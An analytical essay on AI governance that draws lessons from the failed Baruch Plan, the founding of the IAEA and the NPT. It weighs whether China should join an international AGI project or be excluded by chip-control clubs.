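Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to open its territory before the United States disarmed. Five days after his speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that the United States disarm first. Under Gromyko's proposal, countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy them within three months and punish violators under their own laws. Two committees under the Security Council would exchange information and oversee compliance, and the veto would remain.

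On 30 December 1946 the UN commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, according to a newspaper story reprinted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it was effectively dead by early 1947. Token debate continued into 1948, and the commission dissolved in 1949, the year of the first Soviet nuclear test.

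### Why the plan failed

Many people blame the Baruch Plan's terms for the Soviet rejection. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, denounced the plan in October 1946 as a way to keep the American monopoly. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any international authority to be American in practice. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues, in a 2025 paper for RAND, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to cement American dominance. They warn that rivals will also see AI proposals as unfair if those proposals lock in one country's lead.

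But Stalin would probably have refused fairer terms as well. His crash programme was ten months old when Baruch spoke. Stalin's cables from the period, which the historian David Holloway discusses in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that he and Molotov followed the talks closely. The two men added a call for international inspection after Skobeltsyn warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose all verification. Holloway does not think this means they wanted an agreement or thought one possible. That October, a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. He added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either.

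Gromyko's criticism of the Americans had some basis. Zaidi and Dafoe find that Truman had lost interest by mid-1946. Baruch and his associates preferred no deal to further concessions, because they expected the United States to dominate in atomic weapons for decades. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb. Some officials supported the talks because the public liked them, and hoped Moscow would get the blame if the talks failed. Oppenheimer, who had done much to shape the original plan, described Baruch's version as "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".

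Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were also getting worse. The two countries were quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran, and the exposure of Soviet atomic spies in February 1946 turned many Americans against cooperation.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan's failure was "overdetermined" and that better policymaking would probably not have saved it. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have shown it where to bomb the Soviet programme. They think international control might have succeeded only in very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or military parity. They acknowledge that their evidence is thinner on the Soviet side, but Holloway's reading of the cables supports their account.

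They are more encouraging about how far the idea got, since even officials who normally thought in terms of national power supported it. But that support was weak, and secrecy made it weaker. Groves controlled the information, so he could win arguments about how long the American nuclear monopoly would last.

### Two uses of the same failure

People who want China inside an AGI project can take the Baruch Plan as a warning about timing and terms. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which campaigns for a similarly ambitious global treaty, argues along these lines. The United States made its offer after it had the bomb, and on terms that would have kept it ahead for years. On this view, a serious offer to China has to come earlier and treat China as an equal.

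The history is good evidence that a capable rival will reject unequal terms. It is much weaker evidence that equal terms would have succeeded, given how much Stalin wanted his own bomb. It provides little evidence about timing, because the Americans and British never made the early offer that Bohr wanted.

Even so, the warning about terms applies to current proposals. In MacAskill's plan, a country outside the project gets benefits in return for stopping its training of frontier models, while the founders continue theirs. Like Baruch, he asks the rival to give up its main asset first and trust the leader to keep its promises afterward. Aschenbrenner would make an offer only from a winning position, but Baruch's team thought they were already in one, and their plan still failed.

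Opponents of inclusion can answer that a determined rival will refuse foreign control whatever it is offered. The Soviet refusal of the Authority supports this better than refusal of a simple inspection scheme would have, because the Authority would eventually have brought plants and technical knowledge to other countries. But the Soviets would have received those benefits only after exposing their own programme, and the United States was as unwilling to disarm first as the Soviet Union was to let inspectors in.

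The Soviet objection to inspectors also became less of an obstacle once, as Summerscales notes, satellites, seismic monitoring and air sampling made it possible to watch nuclear activities from a distance. Opponents of inclusion could reply that AI is much harder to monitor from outside, so any agreement would need the kind of access that Stalin refused. That is a better argument than assuming that China's leaders today would behave as Stalin did.

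The Baruch Plan's failure also does not show that leaving the Soviet Union out was safe. The combined American and Soviet arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. Some Americans wanted to impose the plan by force. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that threatened Soviet atomic facilities with atomic bombs unless the Soviet Union accepted Baruch's terms. The US government never issued such an ultimatum.

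### No Hiroshima, and a closer rival

In 1946 everyone knew what an atomic bomb could do to a city. Zaidi and Dafoe think this knowledge and the terrible war that had just ended helped officials take such a radical plan seriously. They caution that future technologies may not cause such visible harm before governments try to control them. Nic Lewis, a historian at Los Alamos, asks in Summerscales's article, "Are we in September 1945, for AI?" In one respect we are not, because people still disagree about whether advanced AI could be catastrophic. That disagreement is more like the situation in 1944, when Bohr had to warn two leaders about a weapon nobody had seen used. But he had to do it in secret, whereas people who worry about AI can try to win over the public.

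A shared shock might not help in any case. The bombing of Hiroshima increased support for international control, but it also sped up the Soviet bomb programme. After an AI disaster, governments might agree to joint control, or they might race to master whatever caused it. Waiting for a disaster to make an inclusive project politically possible is therefore risky, even though an earlier offer would probably have less support.

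The United States also had a much bigger lead in 1946 than it has now. It had a monopoly on the bomb, while China is one of the two front-runners in AI. This reduces some of the difficulties Baruch faced. Neither country would have to give up a monopoly in stages, and both would have secrets to reveal, so they could trade concessions of similar value. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that parity would have made such a bargain easier to find in the 1940s.

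But parity could also make cheating more tempting. Extra nuclear weapons add little to a country's strength once it can be sure of retaliating after an attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more powerful AI would stop adding to it. A member that secretly kept its own project going might gain a great deal from a small lead. In a model of technology races that Hatz reviews, Stafford and colleagues also find that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous.

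The 1946 consultants proposed to guard against cheating by giving the Authority a monopoly, so that any uranium mine it did not run would be a warning sign. An inclusive AGI project would need a similar rule for large data centres. If it admitted China but left American and Chinese companies free to train competing models elsewhere, it would have the Authority's wide membership without the monopoly that was meant to make it safe.

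## The IAEA as a model for wider membership

In December 1953, seven years after Baruch's speech, President Eisenhower made the United Nations a much more modest offer. He told the General Assembly that "the fearful engines of atomic might are not ours alone", words that appear at the start of The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025). The Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device that August. The Atomic Development Authority would have owned the world's uranium mines, but Eisenhower suggested only that the nuclear powers, while keeping their bombs, each give some of their uranium and bomb material to a new agency, which would use it in medicine, farming and power stations.

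The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Eisenhower presented "Atoms for Peace" as a way to share civilian nuclear technology and stop weapons from spreading. He also wanted to make nuclear technology respectable despite its dangers, turn public attention away from its military uses, and shape the new world order.

### How the Soviet Union and China came in

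The Soviet Union was unenthusiastic about the idea at first. It wanted countries to renounce the use of nuclear weapons before anything else, and in 1954 Molotov correctly warned the Americans that reactors sent around the world would produce material for bombs. The United States went ahead without the Soviet Union and began drafting a statute with seven friendly states that had nuclear expertise or uranium: Britain, France, Canada, Australia, Belgium, Portugal and South Africa. By 1956 the Soviet Union had changed its mind and joined the drafting, along with Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil. About eighty countries approved the text that October, and the IAEA came into being in July 1957.

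Both sides of the membership debate can cite the IAEA's founding. Friendly states wrote the first draft of its statute, much as Amodei would start with a coalition of democracies and widen it later. But the Soviet Union joined the negotiations while the text could still be changed, and it had a seat on the agency's board from the start.

China took much longer to join the IAEA. The government in Taiwan held the Chinese seat at first. The People's Republic tested its own bomb in 1964 but joined only in 1984, so the agency operated without it for 27 years. When it joined, it did not have to open its weapons plants to anyone.

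### What members agreed to

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, divides the IAEA's work into three tasks in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The agency writes standards for safeguards (the accounting and inspection meant to show that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons), carries out the inspections, and promotes peaceful nuclear research and shares the benefits. It does not build weapons. Its first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and it did not have a model agreement for full inspections until the early 1970s. By 2024 it had 178 member states.

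The NPT gave the IAEA's inspectors most of their importance. Countries that renounced nuclear weapons under the treaty also agreed to let the IAEA check all their nuclear material. In return, they got help with peaceful nuclear energy and a promise that the nuclear-armed states would negotiate towards disarmament. The five recognised nuclear powers, which had all exploded a bomb before 1967, kept their weapons and have voluntarily opened some civilian sites to inspectors.

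Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, stress that the IAEA's monitoring applies largely to regional powers and that the great powers have never submitted to anything as invasive. They also looked for cases where major powers accepted verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute, and found none. The 1972 ban on biological weapons doesn't qualify, because nuclear weapons were a better substitute and the ban had no inspections, and the Soviet Union flagrantly violated it.

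The IAEA is good evidence that rivals will help run a body that mainly inspects other countries, but it provides little evidence about an AGI project. An AI inspectorate would have to focus most on the United States and China, which nuclear inspectors mostly leave alone. A joint project would also require the two countries to do the dangerous work together, which the IAEA never attempted. The part of Eisenhower's plan closest to shared ownership was the common stock of nuclear material, which achieved little because the supplier countries preferred to sell fuel directly to their customers.

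### Did the treaty need mutual vulnerability?

The NPT required a sacrifice from the superpowers, since each had to keep nuclear weapons from its own allies. The United States gave up a plan for a NATO nuclear fleet that West Germany would have shared in. This is relevant to the claim by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty was not possible until the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. According to Hatz's summary, they add that the superpowers also had to see a common interest in stopping further spread, and that a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers develop a shared idea of "AI stability" and of what they would gain by holding back.

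The dates fit fairly well, since the Soviet Union began to support safeguards in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. Before that, it had sided with India and others who resented them. Ferguson (2026) also draws on this period in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, comparing the present AI race with the late 1950s and early 1960s. He wants the United States and China to move quickly to a détente based on AI arms control, before they have a crisis of their own.

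But both superpowers also wanted to keep West Germany from getting the bomb, and the Chinese test of 1964 gave them another reason to worry about who would be next. Vulnerability may have been necessary, but one treaty is not enough evidence to tell. It was clearly not necessary for the IAEA, which opened when few Soviet weapons could reach the United States. Great powers can apparently join a body early if it requires little of them. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* adds that cooperation between the superpowers sustained the non-proliferation system for decades, and that their growing competition is now eroding it.

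If Boudreaux and colleagues are right, the people who want China inside an AI agreement have to say where the mutual vulnerability would come from. One suggested source is sabotage. In a 2025 proposal that Hatz reviews, Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors argue that the great powers could deter each other from seizing a monopoly on superintelligence by threatening each other's AI infrastructure. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that is also a policy recommendation, borrows the idea. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and the world deliberately enters a state of "mutually assured compute destruction". The plan has no joint project. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier, all of their AI research is public, and nobody builds superintelligence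 until 2040.

Nuclear arsenals reached a point where extra warheads added little, and Emery-Xu and colleagues ask whether AI will reach a similar point. Limiting the number of countries with advanced AI may be enough to prevent an accident if developers learn to build safe systems and gain little from riskier ones, but it will only delay an accident if a riskier system always brings a further advantage.

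### Who would belong to an IAEA for AI

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the IAEA to the US Senate as a precedent in May 2023. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, backed a similar body for AI that year, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, pointed to the IAEA as a guide in a 2025 interview. Such calls mostly concern whether to have an agency. More detailed proposals differ on who would belong to it, though they draw on the same few institutions.

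O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, modelled his plan on Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together stop non-members from undercutting these commitments, mainly by denying them advanced chips and cloud computing. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core because they dominate the chip supply chain. Most other states could join if they followed the rules, and a member that broke them could lose access to frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies should qualify, and notes that China has shown some interest in preventing an AI catastrophe.

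Private companies, not this club, would build AI, and each member would regulate its own companies. O'Keefe admits that the plan works less well if governments start developing frontier systems themselves, because states are worse at policing their own programmes than at policing companies. An AGI project is such a case, so someone who wants both the club and the project would also need to explain who would inspect the project.

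The regime that Emery-Xu and colleagues call "NPT+" treats China quite differently. It combines a non-proliferation agreement that keeps advanced AI to a few powers, norms for how those powers may use it, and economic help for everyone else. China would be one of the few, alongside the United States, and neither would have to accept intrusive inspection or a cap on its data centres. That makes the plan easier to agree on, but it leaves the two largest competitors racing with only norms to restrain them. Emery-Xu and colleagues don't claim to know whether this regime, a verified limit on development or an international monopoly would be the most feasible.

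In Belfield's plan, the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies would train frontier models together. He compares this with the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and get some access while the United States makes the main decisions. Against a purely private or a purely American project, he ranks the allied one first for legitimacy, safety and peacefulness, second for security, and last for feasibility. He considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable.

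He also wants an International AI Agency with the IAEA's three tasks, and a "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the NPT. Members of the agreement would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that meet the agency's standards. The agency could also oversee the allied project and monitor the model weights the project sends to licensed users, much as the IAEA monitors reactor fuel.

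Belfield thinks an inspection agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of the general hostility between the United States and China, Chinese anger at the chip controls, and Western fear of espionage. He sees the attraction of including China, since countries in the same forum would have less reason to fear that others were cutting corners on safety. But the chip controls also give other countries a reason to join, and using them as an incentive would be awkward if China were a member. His plan therefore borrows the IAEA's functions but not its unusual membership, which included the Soviet Union from the beginning.

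That gap matters more for AI than it would have for uranium. The United States and China together control over two thirds of the world's AI computing power, according to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024). An agency without China could reassure US allies about one another, but would have no access to the programme they worry about most.

### Chips in place of uranium

All these plans need something inspectors can count. In the AI Frontiers article that rejects the nuclear framework, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn say that AI has no such thing. They describe the non-proliferation system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition. Chips come closest in AI, but smugglers have moved advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better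 algorithms let developers do more with less hardware.

Horowitz and Kahn also object that AI is general-purpose. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and nuclear technology still matters politically mainly because of the bomb. AI is useful almost everywhere, mostly for things other than weapons. A country also either has the bomb or doesn't, whereas the value of AI rises by degrees, so an outsider with a slightly older model still gets much of the benefit. This is a strong argument against trying to tightly restrict AI in general, but a weaker one against a regime for AGI alone, because Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence, which they consider an ambiguous and unproven idea, might give its creator a lasting advantage.

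Klyman and Piliero focus on the distinction between peaceful and military use. A country can run a power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, and the United States has supplied fuel to many countries roughly on the condition that they do neither. No such step separates a model that helps chemists find drugs from one that helps a terrorist make a nerve agent. A reactor is also hard to move across a border unnoticed, whereas people can copy an openly released model anywhere and remove its safeguards for little money.

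Röhrlich replies that the nuclear line was never that firm. Most proliferation crises have been arguments over where it lay, and governments settled it through political, legal and technical bargaining. For example, the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material if they keep running, which is why diplomats have spent years arguing about how far Iran may enrich uranium. In 1974 India exploded what it called a peaceful device, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Röhrlich adds that governments adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones available.

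Her reply is right about the history but doesn't make the two cases fully alike, because the nuclear negotiators could at least define their line in percentages and kilograms. The nearest equivalent in AI is the amount of computing used to train a model. Belfield favours a threshold of about 10<sup>26</sup> operations, above which governments had begun to ask developers for more information. He accepts that this is only a proxy for what a model can do. It will also miss a dangerous model trained more efficiently.

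Chips are easier to track than critics sometimes suggest. Each item on the international list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an advanced AI chip depend on one to three companies. Belfield thinks reports from six firms would be enough to start a chip registry. It would need to cover fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. An inspector could check a chip's location by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply, which would take slightly too long if someone had moved the chip to another continent. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country that loses its supply can't rely on a stockpile for long.

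The smuggling that Horowitz and Kahn describe took place without such a registry, so it doesn't prove that tracking would fail. Chinese production is the harder problem. In 2024, Belfield thought China was years or even decades from making these chips independently. If he was too optimistic, the allies' control over supply will fade, and a registry that covers only their factories will miss a growing share of the world's computing. China would then have to report its chips too, and it has no reason to do that for a club that excludes it.

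Even a complete registry would cover only hardware. In a study of computing and AI governance that Hatz reviews, Sastry and colleagues point out that chips, unlike uranium, give off no radiation to detect, and that the release of trained model weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Inspectors could perhaps confirm that nobody is training a forbidden model, but they could do little about one whose weights are already circulating.

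### Haves and have-nots

Clubs of this kind divide the world, as their designers mostly admit. Emery-Xu and colleagues think NPT+ probably cannot avoid a stratified international system. Belfield expects people to call his chips agreement unfair and arrogant, as they have called the NPT. He argues in its defence that the United States already restricts chips, and that his agreement would at least give countries rules they could meet to get them.

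In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule on chip exports that sorted every country into one of three groups, with almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies. In May, Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the Trump administration intended to repeal the rule before it took effect. Other governments had no vote on their group or on whether the groups would survive. A treaty would give them some protection against such unilateral decisions, though less than they would have if they made the chips themselves.

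Nearly every country joined the NPT despite its unequal terms, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. But India considered the treaty discriminatory, refused to sign it and built a bomb, and Pakistan followed. Resentment of the treaty therefore contributed to some of the proliferation it was meant to prevent.

AI would probably strain such a bargain more. A country that gave up the bomb could still build power stations, hospitals and an army, but one that gave up frontier AI might depend on foreigners for a technology used throughout its economy. The general-purpose objection is strongest here, because outsiders would lose more by staying out and could reasonably demand more compensation.

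O'Keefe accepts that the compensation would have to be ambitious. He notes that some people in poorer countries think the IAEA's benefit-sharing fell short of its promises, and he wants the recipients to lead the design of the AI version. It could include cash, computing capacity or cheap access to models. He worries that a country might take the benefits and then leave. If members share only online access, recipients know that members can cut it off at any time. Handing over chips and model weights would give recipients something they can keep, even if their government later breaks the agreement.

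China would have more reason than most to refuse the lower rank. It stayed out of the NPT until 1992, even though the treaty recognised it as a nuclear-armed state from the start. MacAskill's and Belfield's proposals would both give it a lower status than the NPT did. Under MacAskill's plan, China would be asked to stop training frontier models if it stayed outside the project, and Belfield's chips agreement would probably keep advanced chips from it altogether.
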